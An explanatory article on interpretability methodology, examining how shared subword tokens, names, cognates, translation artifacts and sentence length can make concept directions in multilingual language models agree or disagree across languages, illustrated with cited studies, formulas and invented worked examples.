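# Surface confounds in cross-lingual comparisons of concept directions

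## What is a concept direction, and how is it compared across languages?

A language model turns text into lists of numbers called activations. A concept direction is a vector along which those numbers change when a text gains or loses some concept, such as positive sentiment, truth, negation or grammatical number. Researchers have computed and compared such directions in English, French, Chinese, Yoruba and many other languages. When the directions agree, researchers usually conclude that the model has one language-general concept that it uses the same way in every language, rather than a separate concept for each.

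That conclusion may well be right in many cases, but researchers compute the directions from texts, and texts in two languages can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the concept. A surface confound is a property of the texts' written form or origin that makes directions agree or differ across languages.

### From text to a direction

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into subword tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word usually gets one token and a rare word several. Multilingual models use one vocabulary for all their languages, so the word "film" can be the same token in an English sentence and a French one. In that case, the model's computation for the word starts from the same numbers in both sentences.

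Tokenizers split words into more pieces in some languages than in others. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, counted about 1.14 tokens per word in English, 1.78 to 2.03 in Hausa and 2.57 to 2.95 in Yoruba, depending on the model. Tokenization can also differ within one language. Serbian speakers write in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) notes that the tokenizer produces entirely different token sequences for the two versions of a sentence.

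The model turns each token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each position, every layer adds to the vector, using information from the text up to that point. The running total after layer $l$ is the activation $\mathbf{h}^l$, a vector of $d$ numbers. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a $d$ of 4,096. To get one vector for a whole sentence, researchers either take the activation at the last token, the only one that can draw on the entire sentence, or pool the activations of all tokens.

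To find a direction, researchers also need a contrastive dataset, which contains texts with the concept and texts without it. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, built one for negation in English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. A typical pair is "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". They used 150 such pairs per language to compute the direction and kept other pairs, with different verbs, for testing.

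The standard estimate is the difference-in-means. For language $L$, with $n$ texts on each side,

$$\mathbf{d}_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_i^{-},$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i^{+}$ is the activation for a text with the concept and $\mathbf{h}_i^{-}$ the activation for a text without it. If the texts come in pairs, this is the same as averaging the difference within each pair. Some researchers then divide $\mathbf{d}_L$ by its own length, so that only its orientation remains. The formula contains no definition of the concept, and whatever differs on average between the two sets ends up in $\mathbf{d}_L$.

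A linear probe is a close relative. It is a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and assigns a label according to the sum. Logistic regression is a common way to choose the weights. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, took the difference-in-means itself as the weights: with $\boldsymbol{\theta} = \boldsymbol{\mu}^1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}^0$, the mean for grammatical sentences minus the mean for ungrammatical ones, their probe labels a sentence $\mathbf{x}$ grammatical when $\boldsymbol{\theta}^\top\mathbf{x} > 0$. (They first shift all activations so that their average is zero.)

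An accurate probe does not guarantee a stable direction. Said and colleagues split their sentiment data by topic into two halves and compared the directions computed from each. In one small Gemma 4 model, the two Yoruba directions were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.101 on a scale where 1 means identical. A probe at the same layer still labelled 62.5% of the Yoruba texts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. If directions from two samples of Yoruba differ this much, a poor match between Yoruba and English is no evidence that the model treats the languages differently.

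Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no contrastive dataset to find directions. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions,

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{f} a_f(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}_f, \qquad a_f(\mathbf{h}) \ge 0,$$

where $\mathbf{v}_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $a_f(\mathbf{h})$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training keeps most of the $a_f$ at zero. In the SAEs used in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), only hundreds of features are active at once out of 10,000 to 100,000. Nobody labels the features beforehand. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most and work out from those what it responds to.

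Directions can also change what a model writes. In steering, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text,

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_L,$$

with a positive $\alpha$ to add the concept and a negative one to remove it. Nguyen and colleagues did this while models translated. With the negation direction added, an affirmative sentence comes out negated. A successful probe shows only that information about the concept is present in the activations, whereas successful steering shows that moving along the direction changes the output.

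### Four ways to compare two languages

The most direct comparison takes the direction from each language and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_A, \mathbf{d}_B) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_A^\top \mathbf{d}_B}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_A\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_B\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. This is much closer than chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions rarely have a cosine more than 0.05 away from zero. For negation, Nguyen and colleagues found cosines between 0.48 and 0.82 across their four languages and six models. Zero is not always the right baseline, however, because real activations tend to lie in a narrow cone (anisotropy). *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) points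 out that this inflates the raw cosines between them.

Another method is to train a probe in one language and test it in another. Li and Kim trained probes on English sentences and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. In the Llama models, the English probes succeeded nearly as often as probes trained in the test language, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B they succeeded far less often. Whether a probe transfers between languages can therefore depend on the model as well as the concept.

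Transfer accuracy also depends on the pair of languages. For a probe of verb agreement, *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports transfer accuracy for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 languages, and it falls as the languages become more different in syntax (r = −0.66). A representation shared by similar languages could explain this trend, but shared vocabulary and spelling would predict much the same one, because languages with similar syntax are often related. Four of the 17 probes also did no better than chance in their own language, so they had nothing to transfer. The pairs are ordered because transfer may be better in one direction than in the other. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-1B, probes trained on other languages transferred less well than probes trained on English.

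In a causal version of the same test, researchers steer the model by adding the direction from one language while it processes another. When Nguyen and colleagues used the English negation direction on English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese sentences, it added negation in 48 to 100% of cases and removed it in 77 to 99%, depending on the model and the language. With random directions, the rate was typically 0%. In the three models they tested further, the English direction also worked on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian sentences, none of which had been used to find it. The models translated all the non-English sentences into English, and the researchers added the direction at the tokens of the original sentence, so this experiment mainly tests how a model represents its input. They report similar results with other target languages.

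Negation may be a favourable case for steering across languages. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) covers devices whose conventions vary more between languages, and reports a much smaller effect than the one for negation. Steering with a direction from another language raised the share of texts with the intended device from 12.1% to 20.4%, averaged over 408 comparisons.

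With SAE features, researchers can count instead of measuring angles. They list the features that are active for a sentence in language $A$, do the same for its counterpart in language $B$, and compute the Jaccard overlap, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose an English sentence activates features 3, 8, 15, 21 and 40, and its French translation activates 8, 15, 21, 33 and 52. They share three of seven distinct features, so their Jaccard overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. Jaccard values look lower than one might expect, since each sentence here shares three of its five features, or 60%, with the other.

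*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) applies this to Google's Gemma-3-27B. For the same sentence in Serbian and Russian, written in the same script, the overlap averages 0.50 across all layers, compared with a reference level of 0.13. An overlap of 0.50 between two lists of equal length means that they share two thirds of their features.

### The case for shared concepts

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features of grammar, such as number, gender, tense and case. They studied 23 languages in two models: Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which its developers built for those 23 languages. The sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which every word has grammatical labels and most of the text was gathered separately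 for each language, not translated from one source.

For each concept in each language, they trained a probe on activations from a middle layer of the model. They also trained an SAE on the same layer. They then estimated how much changing each SAE feature's activation would change the probe's output. Testing tens of thousands of features one at a time would have been slow, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect from the slope of the output. For each concept and language, they kept the 32 features with the largest effect.

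For the same concept in different languages, up to 50% of those features were shared, again measured as intersection over union. For two languages, that means 21 or 22 of the 32. One feature, number 22860, was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. Sets of multilingual features for different grammatical values, such as masculine gender and past tense, also overlapped, by 13.9% on average. The overlap reached 40.6% for singular number and masculine gender, probably because many languages mark the two with a single ending or pronoun. The 50% figure is therefore well above the average for different values, but much closer to the highest.

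The ablation experiment is stronger evidence. Brinkmann and colleagues called a feature multilingual if it was on the top list in at least two languages, a loose criterion that a feature shared only by Spanish and Portuguese would meet. When they removed all of these features from Llama-3-8B's activations, probe accuracy fell to 61% on average, which they describe as near chance. When they removed only the most multilingual quarter, it fell to 64%. Removing the other three quarters as well lowered accuracy by only three more points, so the probes relied mostly on a small group of features that many languages share. In a separate test, they fixed the value of one multilingual feature while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, though for some concepts one feature was not enough.

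The overlap figure could overstate how much the languages share, because the SAE learned its dictionary from mostly English text and had little opportunity to learn features needed only for Korean, for example.

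## How can a shared surface feature look like a shared concept?

A difference-in-means direction can include average differences that the researcher never intended. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, where the direction for age also carries gender when most of the old people in the examples are men. A sentiment direction can similarly pick up a name, a typical sentence length or a trace of machine translation. If the texts in two languages have the same imbalance, the directions for those languages will agree partly because of it.

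### What the subtraction removes

Suppose that the activation for text $i$ in language $L$ is a sum of four parts:

$$\mathbf{h}_i = \boldsymbol{\ell}_L + y_i\,\mathbf{c}_L + s_i\,\mathbf{s} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_i.$$

The language part $\boldsymbol{\ell}_L$ is the same for every text in the language. The concept part $\mathbf{c}_L$ is present only if the text has the concept ($y_i = 1$, otherwise $y_i = 0$). The vector $\mathbf{s}$ is the effect of a surface feature, such as a particular name, and $s_i$ is the strength of that feature in the text. The noise $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_i$ includes everything else.

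This simplifies real activations, but some evidence supports writing the language as a separate term. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering models from one language into another, found that simple difference vectors worked better than more elaborate statistical methods.

The difference-in-means is then

$$\mathbf{d}_L = \mathbf{c}_L + (\bar{s}^{+} - \bar{s}^{-})\,\mathbf{s} + (\bar{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}^{+} - \bar{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}^{-}).$$

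The language part cancels out because both classes contain it in full. The surface part also cancels out if its average strength is the same in both classes, however common the feature is overall. A name that occurs in every text adds nothing to the direction, while a name in 80% of the positive texts and 20% of the negative ones adds 0.6 of its vector.

Adding more texts shrinks the noise but not the surface term, as long as the new texts have the same imbalance. A direction can therefore be highly reproducible and still consist mostly of the surface term. Said and colleagues found this in AfroLlama, one of their four models. At an early layer, directions from separate halves of the Yoruba sentiment data had an average cosine of 0.943, which would normally count as excellent reproducibility. But the sentiment direction at that layer had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction separating long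 sentences from short ones.

Whether a surface feature cancels also depends on the method used to find the direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, consider a second feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. The difference-in-means direction still points along truth, but logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from it, because the tilt reduces interference from the second feature. Balancing the texts therefore removes a surface feature's influence more reliably from a difference-in-means direction than from the weights of a trained probe.

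Even for the difference-in-means, making a feature equally frequent in both classes is enough only if the feature has the same effect in each. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) used multiple-choice data with answer letters and positions split equally between the classes. The model was still easier to steer toward the desired answer when that answer had a particular letter or position, which varied by dataset. Balancing removes a letter's average contribution, but the letter may still interact with the behaviour in ways that adding their separate effects doesn't capture.

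### A cosine of 0.8 without a shared concept

The next example is purely illustrative, with made-up numbers that describe no real model. Let the concept parts in languages $A$ and $B$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, so that the two languages share nothing of the concept. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be a surface vector of length 1, perpendicular to both, and let each direction contain $k$ times that vector:

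$$\mathbf{d}_A = \mathbf{c}_A + k\,\mathbf{s}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_B = \mathbf{c}_B + k\,\mathbf{s}.$$

In the product $\mathbf{d}_A^\top\mathbf{d}_B$, every term is zero except the surface vector times itself, which gives $k^2$. Each direction has length $\sqrt{1+k^2}$, so

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_A,\mathbf{d}_B) = \frac{k^2}{1+k^2}.$$

With $k=1$, where the surface leftover is as long as the concept part, the cosine is 0.5. With $k=2$ it is 0.8. If the concept parts do have something in common, with a true cosine of $r$, the formula becomes

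$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_A,\mathbf{d}_B) = \frac{r+k^2}{1+k^2}.$$

The same observed value then fits very different situations:

| True cosine of the concept parts ($r$) | Surface leftover ($k$) | Observed cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

To choose between the rows, a researcher needs information about $k$ that the cosine does not provide. Even a high $r$ would not quite prove that the concept is shared. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a model can represent different features by almost parallel vectors, although this is impossible when the lengths of the vectors involved are tightly limited.

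If the imbalance is severe, $k$ can be as large as 1 or 2. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately skewed dataset in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. They computed each direction as the mean for one concept minus the average of all the concept means, which is similar to the difference-in-means. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. If the concept part is perpendicular to the topic, that corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.6. Two directions contaminated to this degree by the same topic, and otherwise unrelated, would have a cosine of $0.849^2$, or 0.72. The skew also cut the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the drop.

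Successful steering does not rule out such contamination either. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model that answered "entailment" to every question about whether one statement follows from another, and so missed every contradiction. They computed a steering direction by subtracting the mean activation of the model's failures from that of its successes. But success on a contradiction meant answering "contradiction", so the direction captured the answer word. It raised accuracy to 100% when applied only to the kinds of question the model had failed. On questions the model already handled well, it lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to those too. When a surface feature coincides with the label this completely, more data of the same kind cannot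 separate them. One of the remedies Yuan and Vlachos list is to balance the classes so that the label cancels out.

### How names and cognates get tied to the label

Names usually keep their form in translation, at least between languages with the same script. Consider some invented restaurant reviews, written by customers who name the staff they like and leave the others anonymous:

| | English | French |
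|---|---|---|
| Positive | Luigi made us a wonderful dinner. | Luigi nous a préparé un dîner merveilleux. |
| Negative | The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. | La soupe était froide et le serveur était impoli. |

If "Luigi" appears in most positive reviews and few negative ones in both English and French, both sentiment directions contain part of the same name vector. This raises their cosine similarity even if the model doesn't link "wonderful" with "merveilleux". The false agreement can be removed by adding complaints about Luigi ("Luigi served us cold soup", "Luigi nous a servi une soupe froide") until the name is equally frequent in both classes. Balancing only one language would be enough, since the name adds to the cosine only if both directions contain it.

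Cognates are harder to balance. "Excellent" and "terrible" are spelled the same in English and French, and both express sentiment, the concept under study. A dataset that used "excellent" equally often in praise and in complaints would be very unnatural. Agreement between the English and French directions could therefore come from a general sentiment concept or from a few words spelled the same in both languages. Replacing cognates with words that have different forms, such as "tasty" and "savoureux", gives a cleaner comparison.

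Minimal pairs avoid most of this problem. In the negation data of Nguyen and colleagues, the two sentences of a pair have the same subject, verb and object, so any name would cancel exactly. The negation words also look different in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. But negating a sentence makes it longer in all four languages, so a surface difference in length remains.

Even widely used lexicons can contain the same word in two languages with a copied label. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, computed sentiment directions from lists of words and phrases in 11 languages, including Hausa. They used the NRC-VAD lexicon, treating entries with pleasantness scores above 0.8 as positive and those below 0.2 as negative. *Comparable Corpora* (2025) shows that the lexicon's Hausa entries were produced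 by running the English ones through Google Translate and keeping their scores. Google Translate left "abacus" and "abalone" in English. Those two words score about 0.5, too neutral for either list, but a strongly positive word left untranslated would give English and Hausa the same tokens with the same label. Laurent and colleagues remove duplicates when they pool the languages into one list, but that would not help someone comparing directions computed separately for each language.

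The problem also arises in speech. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) matches spoken sentences in many languages with English text. It notes that names of people and places that sound alike across languages could produce correct matches even if the encoder captures none of the sentence's meaning.

### Shared tokens in training and in the test texts

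A model with a shared vocabulary can still have real language-general concepts. Shared tokens can help the model build a common concept during training. They are a surface confound only in the texts that researchers later use to compute directions, where they can be mistaken for a common concept.

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, studied the first role by training 24 small models, each on English and one other language. They varied which tokens the two languages shared but kept the division of words into tokens the same. Models with any shared tokens were better at applying a task learned in English to the other language than models with none. Plausibly, a name such as "Batman" occurs in similar contexts in both languages, and the model learns to treat the surrounding words similarly too. If the model ends up using one sentiment direction for both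 languages, that concept is shared, even if shared tokens led to it.

Training on shared tokens is not always this useful. Some of their models shared only the tokens whose meanings differ most between the languages. For English paired with Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili, the vectors of these tokens became more similar across languages than those of tokens with matching meanings. Researchers still disagree about whether overlap helps overall. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies that found a benefit and others that found that separate tokenizers work better or that overlap harms syntax. Its own results suggest a benefit but don't settle the question.

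Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, trained Dutch–English models in which some identically spelled words had a single starting vector for both languages. Identically spelled words can share a meaning, like "winter", or be false friends, like "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch. When the two languages shared a word's starting vector, its activations in Dutch and English sentences were similar whether or not the meanings matched. The activations for the text before the word remained dissimilar. A researcher who looked only at the shared word could wrongly conclude that a false friend means the same thing in both languages.

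An untrained model has not learned any concepts, so it isolates the second role. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) found that even an untrained model gave English sentences and their Finnish translations more similar activations than random English–Finnish pairs. They could not rule out that shared tokens, such as those in names, caused this. They compared whole activations without subtracting a negative class, so nothing the sentences had in common could cancel. Nothing cancels either when researchers count the SAE features that a sentence and its translation share.

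Leino and Tiedemann's trained models scored far above the untrained model on a measure computed after finding the best linear match between the two languages, which suggests that they shared more than surface features. The same comparison can therefore contain both real sharing and a surface artifact. To tell them apart, researchers can remove the shared tokens from the texts while leaving the trained model unchanged. If the two languages still agree, the agreement is not an artifact of those tokens, although they may have helped to create the concept during training.

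### What translation copies and what it adds

Parallel data, meaning the same texts in several languages, rules out differences in topic but keeps any link between label and content. If positive reviews name Luigi in English, their French translations name Luigi too.

A surface feature can also be linked to a class by chance. Suppose a name occurs in half of all reviews and there are 25 reviews in each class. The name's share will then typically differ between the classes by about 14 percentage points by chance alone. In French reviews collected separately, the name is just as likely to be more common in the other class. Translations of the English reviews keep the same difference, which makes the English and French concept directions more similar.

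*AmericasNLI* (2021) provides evidence that such links survive translation. The dataset consists of sentence pairs translated into Indigenous languages of the Americas. Each pair is labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier given only the second sentence should do no better than guessing, which gives about 33% accuracy, but the best one averaged 44.23%.

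Translation can also reduce the number of words that paired sentences share. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, point out that models rely heavily on this overlap. Translators who work on each sentence separately may choose different words for the same thing.

Translation also leaves traces in text, and subtracting the means affects them like any other surface feature. In another invented example, a trace has an average strength of 0.9 in the positive texts and 0.6 in the negative ones, perhaps because enthusiastic praise comes out more stilted than plain complaints. The direction then contains 0.3 times the trace vector. If the average strength were 0.9 in both sets, the trace would cancel out. Using a translated dataset is therefore not enough to discredit a difference-in-means direction.

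The effect of a leftover of 0.3 depends on the length of the trace vector. If the trace vector is as long as the concept part, $k$ is 0.3 and unrelated concepts would have a cosine of 0.08. If it is four times as long, $k$ is 1.2 and the cosine is 0.59. Both figures assume two translated languages with the same trace. The English originals don't have this trace, so the leftover would lower the cosine in a comparison with them.

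### When the surface hides a shared concept

Surface leftovers can differ in size and even in sign between languages. With $k_A$ in one direction and $k_B$ in the other,

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_A,\mathbf{d}_B) = \frac{r+k_A k_B}{\sqrt{(1+k_A^2)(1+k_B^2)}}.$$

Suppose the true cosine is 0.8, but positive texts are longer than negative ones in language $A$ and shorter in language $B$, so that $k_A = 1$ and $k_B = -1$. The observed cosine is then −0.1, so a largely shared concept appears not to be shared.

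Marks and Tegmark saw something similar within English. "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but both pair two closely associated names. A direction that responds to this association will correlate with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the true–false directions for plain and negated statements were opposite. They then became perpendicular and aligned in later layers, so a researcher who looked only at an early layer would have missed the agreement.

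Prompt format alone can have a large effect on the cosine between directions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed directions for the same behaviours from seven prompt formats, all in English. The cosines between formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the directions steered the model about equally well on average. Part of the difference between directions arose because Braun took the activation at the answer itself for some formats and just before it for others. The directions' effects on individual examples agreed much less than their average effects, so the directions were not interchangeable.

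Noise lowers the cosine as well. Said and colleagues use a standard correction to estimate what cosine to expect between two noisy estimates of a single direction:

$$\sqrt{g(\rho_A)\,g(\rho_B)}, \qquad g(\rho) = \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho},$$

where $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the cosines between directions from two halves of each dataset. They apply it to different sources of text in the same language, and warn that its assumptions may not hold for activations. The formula gives about 0.4 for the unstable Yoruba directions mentioned earlier ($\rho = 0.101$) paired with English ones, for which $\rho$ was between 0.737 and 0.870 across all four models. An observed cosine of 0.4 between the two languages could therefore come from one identical sentiment direction.

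## How much do shared subword tokens and cognates contribute?

Shared tokens can raise the cosine between two concept directions only if the texts contain some, so it helps to count them. The count depends heavily on the method used.

### Counting shared tokens

Most researchers again use the Jaccard overlap, this time between the lists of distinct tokens that the model's tokenizer produces from text in each language.

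A single occurrence puts a token on the list, so large collections of text give surprisingly high values. In the web text on which Kallini and colleagues trained their bilingual models, English and Chinese have a Jaccard overlap of 68%, partly because Chinese web pages contain English words. A frequency-weighted measure instead gives the share of running text that the common tokens make up. For language $A$ it is

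$$F_A = \frac{\sum_{t \in V_A \cap V_B} n_A(t)}{\sum_{t \in V_A} n_A(t)},$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the two lists and $n_A(t)$ is the number of times token $t$ occurs in the text of language $A$. Each language gets its own value. In the same web text, the common tokens make up 71% of the Chinese and over 99.9% of the English.

The Jaccard overlap between two vocabularies and the share of text that the shared tokens cover can differ widely. Kallini and colleagues picked two equally large sets of tokens common to English and Spanish. If the languages shared only one of these sets, the Jaccard overlap would be 16.4% in either case, but one set covers 21% of the English text and the other covers 77%.

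*One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) lists further problems with the raw Jaccard value. Punctuation inflates it, lines that mix two languages add tokens from one language to the other's list, and a larger corpus yields a longer list. Its corrected measure gives less weight to tokens that are rare in one of the languages and compares samples of equal size. However, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports similar results with and without weighting.

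The choice of text matters more, because counting overlap in a general corpus measures how much two languages share overall, rather than how much they share in the test items given to the model.

### Facts that cross between languages

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, measured both shared subword tokens and cognates. They asked three older multilingual models the same 3,070 factual questions in 53 languages, each with about ten candidate answers, and compared each model's rankings of the candidates between pairs of languages. Two languages count as consistent if the rankings agree, even when the top answer is wrong.

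Token overlap predicted consistency much better than language relatedness or syntax did. Across the three models, consistency correlated at 0.69 to 0.74 with overlap in the questions themselves and at 0.61 to 0.65 with overlap in a separate set of 2,000 translated sentences. It correlated at only 0.28 to 0.40 with how closely the languages are related and at 0.14 to 0.22 with how similar their syntax is.

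An example from Qi and colleagues shows why the choice of text matters. Ukrainian and Russian had an overall overlap of 0.76 and were the most consistent pair in BLOOM-3b. But when asked where David Cameron worked, the model answered "London" in Russian and "Moscow" in Ukrainian, and the overlap for that pair of questions was only 0.17. They attribute the error to the low overlap, which is plausible, but a model can get a single question wrong for many reasons.

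They concluded that facts may pass between languages mainly through shared tokens and less through any deeper common representation, but in their last experiment, identical tokens for the key words were not enough to carry a fact across. They chose facts whose subject and object had the same tokens in all the languages compared. They edited BLOOM-3b in English so that it would complete "Steve Jobs worked for" with "Microsoft", and then compared the scores of "Microsoft" and "Apple" in other languages. The false answer's share of the combined score rose to 0.88 in Spanish and 0.76 in Vietnamese, but only to 0.19 in Hungarian and 0.09 in Greek. The other five facts they edited followed the same pattern.

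The correlation also appears in newer models. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on four models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and found an average correlation of 0.69 between English and other languages, ranging from 0.43 to 0.85. The correlation varies a lot with the starting language. Overlap explained about 69% of the variation for facts going from German or Spanish into other languages, but almost none for facts going from Japanese or Chinese.

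Still, languages that share tokens also tend to share a script, a region and borrowed words. Separating the effects of these requires changing the token overlap while holding everything else fixed, which a correlational study cannot do.

### Changing which tokens two languages share

*Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) replaced every character of English text with a different one to create a "Fake-English" that shared no tokens with any other language. Removing the overlap made very little difference to how well the bilingual models transferred between languages.

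Kallini and colleagues got a very different result. They paired English with Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, and trained four models for each pair. To stop two languages from sharing a token such as "actor", they gave it a separate ID in each language, so the model starts with two unrelated vectors for the word and has to learn any connection between them. One model per pair kept all the shared tokens, one kept none, one kept only those with similar meanings in the two languages, and one kept only those with dissimilar meanings. To sort the tokens by meaning, the researchers averaged an existing model's activations over 100 occurrences of each token in each language and compared the averages.

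They then trained each model on an English reasoning task, XNLI, and tested it in the other language. The task has three possible answers, so guessing gives about 33%. These are the accuracies in the second language:

| English paired with | All tokens shared | Only similar meanings | Only dissimilar meanings | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
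| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Without shared tokens, transfer nearly disappeared, even between English and Spanish. All 24 models scored between 74% and 80% in English, so they had learned the task well enough. Results were similar for question answering (XQuAD, which has no Swahili). On a scale from 0 to 100, the Spanish score fell from 52.8 with full overlap to 7.5 with none, and the Chinese score fell from 26.1 to 2.7.

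Whether shared tokens had similar meanings mattered most for distant languages. In Arabic question answering, the model that shared only similar-meaning tokens scored 29.0, while the model that shared only dissimilar-meaning tokens scored 9.5. For Spanish and German, the XNLI results hardly depended on which kind the languages shared, even though similar-meaning tokens make up only 10 to 20% of the text and dissimilar-meaning tokens up to 80%.

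A second test relates more closely to concept directions. For each language pair, the researchers took the 500 tokens with the most similar meanings and the 500 with the least similar, and compared each token's average activation in the two languages at a middle layer. They report Cohen's $d$, the difference in average similarity between the two groups divided by the typical spread within a group. A positive value means that tokens with more similar meanings also have more similar activations in the two languages.

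With all tokens shared, $d$ ranged from 1.3 for Arabic to 2.5 for German. With none shared, it was smaller but still positive, from 0.5 for Chinese to 1.0 for Spanish. The models had therefore linked some words across languages from context alone. When the languages shared only tokens with dissimilar meanings, $d$ was about zero for Spanish and German. It was between −1.0 and −1.6 for the other four pairs, where the order reversed as described earlier.

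These models have only 85 million parameters, not counting the token vectors, so they may be too small to connect two separate vocabularies. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) makes that explanation less likely. Gaber and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers. They added invented facts to the training text, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and measured how much training on a fact in one copy helped the model answer questions in the other, relative to training on it in the same copy. The result was −2.6% for a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% for the largest one, both effectively zero.

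When the two copies shared only the most frequent 2% of tokens, the figure rose to 59.9%. The frequency of the shared tokens mattered as well as their number. Sharing 8% of the vocabulary gave 66.9% when those tokens covered 69% of the running text, but 51.7% when they covered 47%. The frequency-weighted measure therefore predicts this kind of transfer better than the share of vocabulary in common.

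Sharing tokens at random did not help. When the two copies of English used the same tokens with scrambled meanings, transfer was again −2.6%. This may not contradict Kallini and colleagues, who found that sharing tokens with dissimilar meanings improved transfer. Their dissimilar tokens were only the lower half of a similarity ranking, and many may still have had related uses in both languages.

Gaber and colleagues also compared the token vectors in their two copies of English. Matching tokens had an average cosine of 0.012, so the vector for "dog" in one copy was no closer to "dog" in the other than chance would predict. A single linear map from one copy to the other raised the cosine to 0.560 on tokens not used to fit it. The model had learned much the same structure twice, in different orientations. This may partly reconcile their results with the Fake-English experiment, because similar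 structure can arise without shared tokens even when facts learned in one copy do not automatically transfer to the other.

Ordinary multilingual models do better than this, even for words that have no letters in common. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Tomato, Tomato, Tomate*, grouped the token vectors of multilingual BERT by similarity and found translations in different scripts in the same group. They then replaced each group with a single vector, leaving 5% as many vectors. After some further training, the model kept over 90% of its performance on classification tasks. So two words can have similar vectors without sharing a token. However, the model was trained on 104 languages with many tokens in common, and these shared tokens may have helped bring the translations together.

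### What a shared word contributes by itself

In the Dutch–English models of Škrjanec and colleagues, the similarity from a shared starting vector appeared at layer 5 and was still present at layer 12, the last layer. The study covers 2,806 cognates and loanwords and 511 false friends.

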